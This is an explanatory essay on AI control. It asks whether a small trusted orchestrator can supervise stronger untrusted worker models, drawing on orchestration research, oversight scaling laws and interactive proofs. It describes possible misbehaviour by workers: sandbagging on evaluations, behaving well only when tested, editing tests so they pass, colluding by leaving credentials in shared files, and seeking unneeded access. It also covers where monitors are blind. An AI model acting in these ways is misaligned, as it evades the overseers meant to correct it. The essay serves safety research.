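# Trusted orchestrator models supervising untrusted worker models

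## What are orchestrators and workers, and what makes a model trusted?

An orchestrator is an AI model that divides a job into parts, assigns them to other AI models, called workers, and combines the results. Software companies build these systems mainly for programming and research, because a single model is slow on a large project and can process only a limited amount of material at once.

An orchestrator is also in a position to supervise, because it assigns each worker's task, controls what the worker sees, and receives the results first. If people have good grounds to trust a small model and weaker grounds to trust the powerful models that do the work, they might put the small one in charge for safety. AI safety research has studied weaker trusted models as checks on stronger untrusted ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,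 Galeev et al., 2026) still lists the approach as an open research problem. The problem is harder when the orchestrator must direct the stronger models as well as check them, and must notice when they gather more resources than their tasks need or drift together from what their owner wants.

### How a job passes between models

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". A model instance is one running copy of a model, and a company can run a hundred instances of the same model at once. They share their training, and so probably many of their tendencies, but each behaves differently because its context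 is different.

Context is everything an instance can read while it works: its instructions, the messages it receives, the files it opens and the results its tools return. The model acts only on what is in its context, and *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) bases its whole account of how agents work on this fact. Context is also finite. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) ran into this limit in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, when they had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of a theorem from quantum physics. No single session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing library of proofs, the state of the current proof and the intended theorem at once, so an orchestrator split the work among specialized agents.

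A tool permission is a rule about which tools an instance may use, and on what. *Create custom subagents*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding product Claude Code, describes one type of worker that can search and read files but cannot write or edit them. (Many developers call workers "subagents".) In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, the orchestrator gives each worker a list of file locations it may touch, which can include only locations the orchestrator itself may touch. The surrounding software enforces permissions, whereas an instruction is only text in the worker's context that the worker might not follow.

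Anthropic gave the arrangement a widely used name in late 2024, when Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described an "orchestrator-workers" pattern. What set it apart from simpler designs was that nobody fixes the subtasks in advance. The orchestrator looks at the job and decides how to split it, a step known as decomposition. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, give the most exact description of what happens next. When the orchestrator creates worker number $i$, it specifies

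$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

so that the worker has the role $r_i$, runs on the model $m_i$, may use the tools in the set $\tau_i$ and starts from the context $c_i$. The run as a whole has a budget $B$, which caps things like the number of steps, the number of workers, the time and the money. The notation is handy for thinking about supervision, since a worker that wants access to another system is asking for a larger $\tau_i$, and a worker that wants more computing time or more helpers is asking for a larger share of $B$ or for a larger $B$.

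The worker then does its part in its own context and reports back. In Claude Code the report is a summary, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read every search result and log. This makes it harder to use the orchestrator as a supervisor, because by default it sees only what the worker includes in its report. The orchestrator can look further. *ClawArena-Team*, for example, gives it a separate command for inspecting a worker. But everything it reads takes up some of its limited context.

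After the workers report back, the orchestrator combines their reports, sends out new subtasks or ends the job. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides the orchestrator's role into five decisions: when to create a worker, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the 84 works in Zhang's collection offered a way to explicitly train the decision of when to stop using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

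Agents can also work together without an orchestrator. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts centralized systems, in which one agent directs all the others and collects their results, with decentralized ones, in which agents negotiate plans as peers. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes trying something close to a decentralized system at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for each other. Even after the waiting problem was fixed, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin's team then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them without attending to the larger plan, and this solved most of the problems. Developers therefore have reasons unrelated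 to safety for using an orchestrator, and the safety proposal concerns which model should fill that role.

### A planner with 100 workers

Suppose a company has an AI system maintain its software. A small model, the planner, acts as orchestrator. It directs 100 workers, all instances of a much more capable model. The company is the principal, the party on whose behalf the system acts.

An engineer asks the planner to replace an outdated encryption library everywhere the company uses it. The planner assigns different workers to find the affected programs, rewrite them and test the new versions. One worker then reports that its tests need another 200 hours of computing time to finish. Another asks for credentials for the customer database because the old library may have encrypted records there. A third has found four times as much affected code as expected and asks for five more workers.

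All of these requests could be what the job needs, and a conscientious human engineer might make the same ones. The planner can't refuse every request and still get much maintenance done, but granting them all would soon give the workers free access to the company's systems. It has to judge which requests are justified, even though it understands the software less well than the workers do.

The numbers in the example are now ordinary. Zhang cites the Chinese developer Moonshot, which reported up to 100 workers under one orchestrator for its Kimi K2.5 system and 300 for its successor, K2.6. In a Cursor experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January, hundreds of agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

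The example has an unusual capability gap, in that the workers are more able than the orchestrator that supervises them. In commercial systems, the workers tend to be no more able than the orchestrator. For example, Anthropic's documentation suggests sending subtasks to faster, cheaper models to save money, and Anthropic's general-purpose worker runs by default on the same model as the conversation that created it. There is some evidence that small models can direct large ones, but most experience with orchestration comes from systems whose orchestrator is at least as able as its workers, and that experience may not apply when the workers are more able.

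### Two grounds for trust

Calling a model trusted means accepting, on stated evidence, that it is not working against its principal. It does not require proof that the model is safe. An untrusted model may be harmless, but nobody has shown that it is safe, so a careful user treats it as possibly working against the principal. In the example, the company trusts the planner but not the workers, and it needs a reason for the difference.

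One possible reason to trust the planner is its record in tests. Testers place the model in many situations, including some in which it could gain by cheating or exceeding its instructions. If it behaves well throughout, they conclude that it will probably behave well in use. This inference is weakest for the models that matter most. Casper and colleagues report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. A model that recognized a test could behave well only until the test was over.

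The other reason is weakness. On this view the company need not settle what the planner would like to do, because the planner is not able enough to deceive its testers or to carry out a hidden plan. Google DeepMind published an argument of this type in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining it. The argument runs as follows. Let $H$ stand for severe harm that the model causes by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, $S$ for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ for situational awareness, roughly the model's grasp of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. DeepMind argued that

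$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

Such harm would require both abilities, and the model lacks at least one of them. The conclusion follows from these two premises, but the reviewers found problems with both.

DeepMind supported the premise that the model lacks the abilities with tests in which Gemini did poorly. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model fails at the particular tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that matters, which is that it lacks the same abilities in real use. One reason is that Gemini might have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, and DeepMind had no proof that it wasn't. The reasoning could become circular, since a low score shows weakness only if the model is too weak to fake a low score. Using a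 small model partly avoids this problem. Its size and its failures on ordinary tasks, where it had no motive to fail, are harder to fake than the score on a stealth test. They make it more plausible that the model lacks the abilities, though they don't measure those abilities directly.

Barrett and colleagues also dispute the premise that harm requires stealth, pointing to accidents that involved none. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents resulted from privileged access combined with the failure of ordinary controls. The company's planner has extensive privileged access, since it can approve changes and hand out credentials. Being unable to deceive anyone would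 not stop it from making mistakes, and a weak model may well make more of them.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not made clear whether it was vouching for the model alone or for the model with its tools and the context it accumulates in use. This objection is especially serious for an orchestrator. A company might show that the orchestrator alone cannot deceive its testers, but in deployment it can call on 100 stronger models, some of which might supply the ability to deceive that it lacks. Its own behavior may also get worse as it works. Situational awareness is useful in a product, and developers are trying to increase it, so evidence that a model is weak has to be gathered again for each new version.

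Even with these defects, weakness is probably the better reason for trusting a small planner over its workers. The central difficulty is that evidence of weakness is strongest for small models, while supervision requires capable ones. (The smallest orchestrator that Gao and colleagues tested was noticeably worse at delegating work and combining results.) If the company switches to a more capable planner, the capability gap shrinks, but weakness becomes a poorer reason for trust and the company must rely on behavioural tests, which are least reliable for capable models. If it keeps the small planner, its supervisor may be too simple either to deceive or to notice deception. Spotting a trick is sometimes easier than devising one, and the proposal depends on this being true of the tricks its workers could play.

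### Three ways the work could go wrong

Suppose the worker that asked for the customer database needed only a few sample records, and it has now asked for permanent access. This is resource-seeking, which means acquiring more computing time, money, access or workers than the assigned job needs. Casper and colleagues list it first in their table of agent hazards, with least privilege as the remedy. Under least privilege, an agent should hold only the permissions its current task requires. The rule is sound, but in this example the planner has to know what the task requires, and most of what it knows about the task comes from the worker making the request.

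Several workers might instead collude, meaning that they cooperate against the principal's wishes and toward an end the principal did not set. For example, one worker could request credentials it has a good reason to hold and leave them in a file. A second worker, with no such reason, could pick them up, and a third, assigned to review changes, could approve the result. Each request might look reasonable on its own, so a planner that judged them separately could approve them all. The workers wouldn't need a way to send messages, because they all read and write the same code. Casper and colleagues note that researchers on multi-agent systems have made progress against undesirable collusion, but that nobody has yet applied their techniques to the most advanced AI models.

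The remaining possibility is drift, a gradual move of the system's behaviour away from what the principal wants, which can happen whether or not any worker intends it. For example, each of the 100 workers might leave its temporary credentials in place after finishing a task, in case a later worker needs them. A year later the system could have standing access to nearly everything the company owns, without anyone having decided that it should. Because the workers are copies of one model, they are likely to make similar choices, and the effects add up, whereas the choices of 100 different people might partly cancel out.

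Lu and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Early in their project, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove, then built many later results on it. Every step passed the computer check and the theorem was correct, but it covered a much smaller class of cases than the physicists had asked for. The agents corrected this only after human reviewers pointed it out. Lin likewise found that Cursor's agents needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift.

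The company needs more than one safeguard against these three dangers. It can refuse a greedy request when it arrives, but it can detect collusion only by comparing what several workers have done. Innocent drift may leave no suspicious act to find, even though the workers' actions add up to a result nobody wanted.

To protect the company, the planner would have to be able to direct workers more capable than itself and judge work it could not have done. It would have to decide how much each worker may see, recognize when workers are influencing one another or coordinating, and detect drift that shows only in the system as a whole. It would also need the power to stop the problems it detects at a cost the company will accept, and it would have to stay trustworthy through months of reading what untrusted models write to it. Even with all these abilities, the planner might still head a system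 that accumulates power if the company's tasks keep rewarding it for doing so.

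## Can a small model direct workers more capable than itself?

A small model can direct more capable workers on problems with checkable answers. The clearest demonstration is the Conductor, a model from the Japanese company Sakana AI with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained it to direct much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest available (*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, 2025).

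### Three lists

Given a problem, the Conductor reasons in text and then writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists of equal length. One list holds the subtasks in ordinary English, another gives the number of the worker assigned to each subtask, and the third, the access list, determines whose earlier answers each worker will see. Software then runs the steps in order, and the last worker's answer is the system's answer.

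Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with a small programming problem. A stretch of neighbouring items in an array is "complete" if it contains as many distinct values as the whole array, and the task is to count the complete stretches. (The array 1, 2, 1 has three of them: 1, 2; then 2, 1; and the whole array.) The Conductor's plan had two steps:

| Subtask | Worker | Earlier answers the worker sees |
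|---|---|---|
| Develop an efficient algorithm for counting complete subarrays | Model 2 | None |
| Write the previous agent's algorithm in Python | Model 0 | All |

The Conductor didn't need to work out the algorithm. Its first instruction did little more than restate the problem. Its main contribution was to separate devising the algorithm from coding it, and to choose a worker for each. In this basic version, it writes the entire plan before any worker starts, so it never reads their output.

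The Conductor learned to write such plans by reinforcement learning. For each training problem it wrote 64 different plans, the software carried them all out, and plan $i$ earned

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the software could not read the lists} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the lists were readable but the final answer was wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the final answer was right.} \end{cases}$$

Training then made a plan more or less likely according to how it compared with the other plans for the same problem:

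$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{64})}.$$

Suppose 16 of the 64 plans succeed and the other 48 are readable but wrong. The mean reward is 0.625, so each successful plan gets $A_i \approx 1.7$ and each failed one gets about $-0.6$. The calculation doesn't depend on how the workers reached the answer. The training set had 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Training for 200 iterations of four problems each, on two graphics processors, was enough.

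### Better than its best worker

With the workers on their most generous settings, the Conductor's team scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The best single worker on that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84.8%, a difference of about five questions. Over seven tests, the team averaged 77.27, against 74.78 for GPT-5, the best worker overall. Using the best single worker for each test would have averaged about 75.8, so about one point of that gain requires no teamwork. That leaves roughly 1.5 points for choosing workers question by question and for collaboration.

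A team also uses more computation than a single model, which could explain the remainder. Nielsen and colleagues therefore ran a tighter comparison on four tests, setting the workers' private reasoning to a minimum and capping each output at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The Conductor averaged 72.35 and the best single worker 64.14. Letting each worker revise its answer up to five times raised the best single-worker score only to 64.52, and allowing five times as much output raised it to 67.60. The planning therefore seems to add something that extra computation by one model doesn't.

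Early in training, the Conductor's plans contained sensible subtasks but no checking. Later, it often had one worker plan, another carry out the plan and a third verify the result. On hard programming problems, it had Gemini and Claude plan together and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers but did somewhat worse, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to less skilful instructions. Reducing an orchestrator's size therefore seems to harm its instructions more than its choice of workers, which is relevant when deciding between a weak orchestrator that is easier to trust and a stronger one that directs better.

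These findings date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the workers involved. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial successor, Fugu-Ultra, which writes the same three lists under the same reward. Its workers include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it beat the best of those three on seven of eleven tests. It scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, against 69.2 for Opus, and 95.5 on GPQA Diamond, against 94.3 for Gemini. It fell slightly short on a scientific coding test and two tests of long documents. Version 1.1 scored up to 7.9 points higher than the original, according to The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*.

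A poor choice of worker can also lower performance by more than orchestration raises it. Plain Fugu, a faster product that picks one worker at a time and writes no instructions, scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is ten points below Claude Opus 4.8, which it could have picked every time. Different test set-ups may account for part of the gap, since Sakana AI used scores from the workers' own developers where it could.

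### Delegation as a separate skill

The Conductor plans blind, but an orchestrator can also read each result before deciding what to do next. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained one at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their Orchestrator-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, reasons, calls a tool or another model, reads the reply and repeats, for up to 50 turns. Its reward for a run $\tau$ was

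$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M(\tau) \cdot P & \text{if the run solved the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$M(\tau)$ is a list of measurements of the run: whether it was correct, what it cost, how long it took and how often it used each tool. $P$ is a matching list of weights for the user's preferences. For instance, a user who prefers private local search to web search would give local search more weight. The training needed only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts, according to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*.

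Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines. GPT-5 with basic tools, such as web search and a program for running code, scored 35.1%. Averaged over this test and another, Orchestrator-8B's runs cost 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes, compared with 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was one of the models Orchestrator-8B could call, so these results compare GPT-5 alone with a system that includes it.

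What happened when other models took the orchestrator's place is more informative:

| Orchestrator, with the same tools and models to call | Humanity's Last Exam | Average cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained for the role | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the role | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | 37.1 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 did much worse as an orchestrator than with basic tools alone. Su and colleagues found that it delegated most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B instead relied on GPT-5 most of the time, which was expensive but worked fairly well. With basic tools alone it had scored only 4.7, so most of its final score came from access to better models. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds.

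So a model can be better at delegating problems than at solving them, or the reverse, and this is probably the main reason a small orchestrator can work at all. Newer models still show this gap. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 166 office and research tasks. They judged in advance that 89 of the tasks called for delegation and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it, while MiniMax-M3 failed to delegate on 79.7% of the tasks that did.

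Those advance judgments deserve some caution. Kimi K3 skipped about half of the recommended delegations, yet it was the only model that succeeded more often, worked faster and cost less when it delegated. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their recommended plan for every task. It succeeded about as often as a single agent and took fewer steps, but cost roughly three times as much. Good delegation may therefore speed up the work without improving the answers, at least when the helpers have no special strengths to combine.

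### New workers for an old planner

A company that replaces its worker models every few months may also have to retrain its orchestrator. Sakana AI retrains Fugu's coordinators as new frontier models appear, and adding a top model takes about two weeks of training and evaluation, as The Decoder reported. With a trusted orchestrator, the company would also have to gather new evidence that the orchestrator can be trusted each time it changed workers.

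Orchestrator-8B could handle some changes to the models it called. When Su and colleagues replaced those models with ones not used in its training, it scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 17.8 for the best untrained orchestrator given the same replacements. It relied on a short description of each model, which another model had written based on the new model's attempts at ten tasks.

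Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, went further and kept the workers' identities from the planner altogether. Their planner, also built on Qwen3-8B, first splits the job without any information about who will do it. A separate program, the matcher, then estimates how well the available workers suit each subtask. The planner sees only a six-number summary of those estimates, from which it decides whether a subtask needs one worker, a debate, a review or some other arrangement. The matcher makes the actual assignments. It has already tried every worker $w$ on a fixed set of sample tasks, and it scores the worker's suitability for subtask $s$ as

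$$\hat{u}_w(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\, o_{w,j},$$

where $o_{w,j}$ is 1 if the worker solved sample task $j$ and 0 if it failed, and the weight $\alpha_j(s)$ is larger the more closely that sample resembles the subtask. A new worker only has to attempt the samples, and the planner stays as it was.

With an entirely new set of workers, this system averaged 50.2 over eight tests, close to the 51.5 it had scored with its original set. A version of the Conductor fell from 44.0 to 40.9, about the same as the best single worker's score. Wu and Lu found that splitting the job well accounted for most of the benefit. When they kept the planner's subtasks but gave each to a single worker, with no debates or reviews, the average fell only from 51.5 to 50.4.

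A planner that never changes would suit the company well, because the company could gather evidence about one model and keep relying on that evidence. But the original workers had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the planner was about as capable as they were. The same division of labour may not work when the workers are far more capable than the planner.

### Putting the strongest model in the lead

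Anthropic made the opposite choice in the research system it described in June 2025, in which Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, led Claude Sonnet 4 workers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the lead agent analyses the request, plans a strategy and starts several workers that search in parallel. The workers send it summaries of what they find. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reported that this system beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on its internal research test.

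That figure is much larger than any gain from the Conductor, but good direction may explain less of it. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*. A group of workers with separate contexts can read more than one model can. Anthropic's result doesn't show that the lead has to be the strongest model, because the comparison did not include a weak lead with strong workers.

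There are still good reasons to use the best model as the lead. Open-ended research requests have no answer key, so a developer can't easily use them to train a small planner the way Nielsen and colleagues trained theirs. The lead must also decide when the evidence is sufficient and write a report from it, whereas the Conductor leaves the final answer to a worker. Ding and colleagues list other products that use a main agent with helpers, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and these handle similarly open-ended work. However, Sakana AI sells Fugu, a product whose workers it describes as more powerful than the models that direct them.

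### What the rewards leave out

NVIDIA calls its orchestrator a "supervisor" over other models and tools, meaning that it decides which one does each task. The company with the 100 maintenance workers needs a stronger kind of supervision, which neither the Conductor nor Orchestrator-8B learned to provide.

Suppose the company trained its planner with the Conductor's reward. If the workers replace the encryption library and the tests pass, the planner receives a reward of 1, even if one worker also kept permanent access to the customer database. If the planner refused that access and the job failed as a result, it would receive 0.5. Apart from any effect on the planner's own aims, such training favours granting whatever a worker requests. NVIDIA's reward is somewhat better because it penalises spending and time, which would discourage an unnecessary 200 hours of computing, but it doesn't penalise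 access. A designer could add a penalty for access, but would first have to know which permissions each task really needs, which is what the planner finds hard to judge.

The workers in these experiments were also cooperative, as far as anyone could tell. The Conductor's workers received a subtask and returned text, with no way to request credentials or more helpers. Over thousands of graded attempts, an orchestrator can learn to avoid a worker that often gives bad answers. It is much less likely to learn to avoid one that answers well throughout training and misbehaves once, months later. The record of solved sample tasks that Wu and Lu's matcher uses has the same limitation, because it measures ability, and an untrusted worker may be very capable.

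An extended version of the Conductor, which could read the outcome of its first plan and then write another, came closest to noticing a problem. On a coding test where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, it moved work to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0, or about three more problems out of 148. This shows that it can react to poor work when nobody is trying to hide it.

More often, a strong worker caught the mistakes. In one Fugu-Ultra run, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and confirmed that it was reachable. Claude Opus 4.8, which the orchestrator had assigned to look for risks, found that a leftover process had sent the reply, so the check hadn't shown that the new server was reachable. The orchestrator deserves credit for requesting a review, but Opus identified the fault. The company's planner could also request a review, but its reviewers would be instances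 of the same untrusted model as the builders. Without a review, the results can be worse. Ding and colleagues looked at tasks that a single agent had solved but a team had failed, and in more than half of them a helper's failure had carried through to the final result.

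## Can a weaker model judge the work of a stronger one?

A weaker model can often judge a stronger one's work if the work comes with something simple to check. When a worker replaces the encryption library in a company program, the planner can run the program's tests and see that two failed without knowing any cryptography. Mathematics has more extreme cases. Nobody knows a reliably fast way to find values for thousands of true-or-false variables that satisfy thousands of logical conditions, but anyone given such values can check the conditions one at a time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses this example to show how oversight could work if the AI supplied evidence that made its answer easy to check.

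Now suppose the company asks a worker for a 60-page paper on whether to move all its software to another cloud provider. The planner can't check the paper by running a test. It would have to know whether the cost forecasts are reasonable, which options the worker left out and whether a risk on page 40 undermines the recommendation on page 3. That takes much of the knowledge needed to write the paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from social science. An AI agent could calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and build its paper around the most surprising one. Even if every number in the paper were correct, a reader couldn't see the numbers the agent dropped.

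Most of the planner's decisions fall between these two cases. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and Li and colleagues point out that AI systems in training often cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass. Checking work can even be harder than doing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to find the fault in a subtly wrong program, although they could write a correct program for the same problem.

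### Oversight as a game

How far behind can an overseer fall and still do its job? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this by treating oversight as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, and the Houdini tries to get past it. They rated models with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

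$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Every model received two ratings for each game, one for playing as Guard and one for playing as Houdini. A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against a Houdini with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then modelled skill at a game, $E_d$, as a function of general ability, $g$:

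$$E_d(g) = E_{\min} + \alpha\,\bigl(\min(\max(g, g_1),\, g_2) - g_1\bigr).$$

Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play properly and stays at the lowest rating, $E_{\min}$. Above $g_2$ it gains nothing from being smarter. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. A simple counting game with a known perfect strategy produced roughly this shape. The four games that resemble real oversight showed mostly straight lines, but the slopes differed:

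| Game | What the Guard must do | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Read an argument between two models and pick the side that is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify and vote out a hidden killer | Both improve, Guards faster |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | Both improve, Houdinis faster |
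| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Guards improve, Houdinis stay mostly level |

In Debate, the Houdinis are the two debaters. They argue against each other, so extra skill on one side cancels extra skill on the other, while a better judge still judges more accurately. In Wargames, models of all strengths tried much the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones escaped no more often. In Backdoor Code, which looks the most worrying for the company because its workers write software all day, stronger Houdinis did better because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those written by weaker models.

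Engels and colleagues also studied chains of overseers. The company might have its planner check an intermediate model and, if that model passes, trust it to check the workers. Every check must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the workers are 500 points ahead of the planner in general ability and 300 points ahead at the oversight game itself, and that $\alpha$ is 1 for both sides. Checking the workers directly succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer at each step is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the total to 16%. Chains help much more in games that favour the Guard when both players are equally able, where they can raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the game favours the Houdini, a single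 step is best, because a chain only adds more chances to fail.

Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were low: 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by flipping a coin.

These figures are not reliable estimates of the planner's actual chances. The models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines past the data. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better. Chatbot Arena scores also partly measure what people like in an answer. In Debate, Recchia and colleagues point out, the questions never got harder. The stronger judges may have done well because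 they already knew the answers, which would not help a planner judge work beyond its own knowledge. The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages. They suggest that the company should look for forms of checking in which being smarter helps the worker little and the planner a lot.

### Ten harmful steps

A harmful plan usually takes several steps, which seems to favour the overseer. Suppose a worker needs ten harmful steps to gain permanent control of the customer database, and the planner catches each one with probability 0.3. If its misses are independent, the chance that all ten pass unseen is

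$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. A mediocre overseer would stop nearly every such plan.

But the planner may miss steps for a reason that applies to all of them, such as not understanding how database permissions work. If it therefore catches either every harmful step in the plan or none, its misses are perfectly correlated, and the plan goes undetected 70% of the time. The planner catches three in ten harmful steps on average in both cases, so a test that scored it one step at a time would not show the difference.

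Even an imperfect correlation can cause most of the loss in detection. Suppose the planner catches 60% of harmful steps in half of all plans, and none in the other half because they involve something it doesn't understand. It still catches 30% on average, but half of all ten-step plans now get through. A capable worker would also have some choice over which kind of plan to make.

Running several copies of the planner may help little, because copies tend to miss the same things. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges decide which of two statements was true, after giving some judges false beliefs about the topic. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven copies of one model discussed the question, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%,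 a change small enough to be chance. Panels of seven drawn from different models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The company would probably gain more from adding a second trusted model by another developer than from adding six copies of the planner, although it would need evidence that it could trust that model too.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve, shows that a weak checker can sometimes verify claims it could never have worked out itself, if it can question whoever makes them.

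A colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, the man puts the socks behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, his friend will always know. If they are the same, his friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he cannot see the difference himself, because he kept his coin tosses secret and asked questions that a liar could not reliably answer.

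This is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time and a source of random numbers questions a prover of unlimited power to decide whether a statement is true, as Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser describe in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Theorists have shown that the verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time.

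Adding a second prover lets the verifier check more. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a model with two all-powerful, untrusted provers who cannot communicate while the verifier questions them. Detectives do the same when they question two suspects in separate rooms. A single suspect can adjust each answer to fit the questions so far, but two suspects who don't know what the other was asked have to keep to one story. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such a verifier can check every problem in NEXP, a class in which just writing out a solution could take exponentially long. *Lecture 26*, from a University of Maryland course, goes through a proof.

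A planner with 100 workers has plenty of provers to question, but the two-prover theorem requires the provers to be out of contact during the questioning. The company's workers all read and write the same code, which gives them a way to communicate. It doesn't matter in itself that they are copies of one model, because the theorem allows provers to agree on a strategy beforehand.

Other conditions are harder to meet. The theorems concern statements with an exact mathematical meaning, which "this worker needs permanent access to the database" lacks. They also require a verifier that follows its procedure without error, but a language model can misread an answer or be swayed by a confident tone. An honest prover may need enormous computing power to answer the verifier's questions, so an honest worker might fail the test. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises an objection to the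 whole approach: an AI's advantage over its overseer may lie less in computation than in facts it has learned about the world. If a worker knows from experience that a database fails under heavy load, the planner may have no calculation to check.

### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way to apply the idea to ordinary language. Two equally strong models take opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides who has won. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, leaving the judge only a small point to settle at the end.

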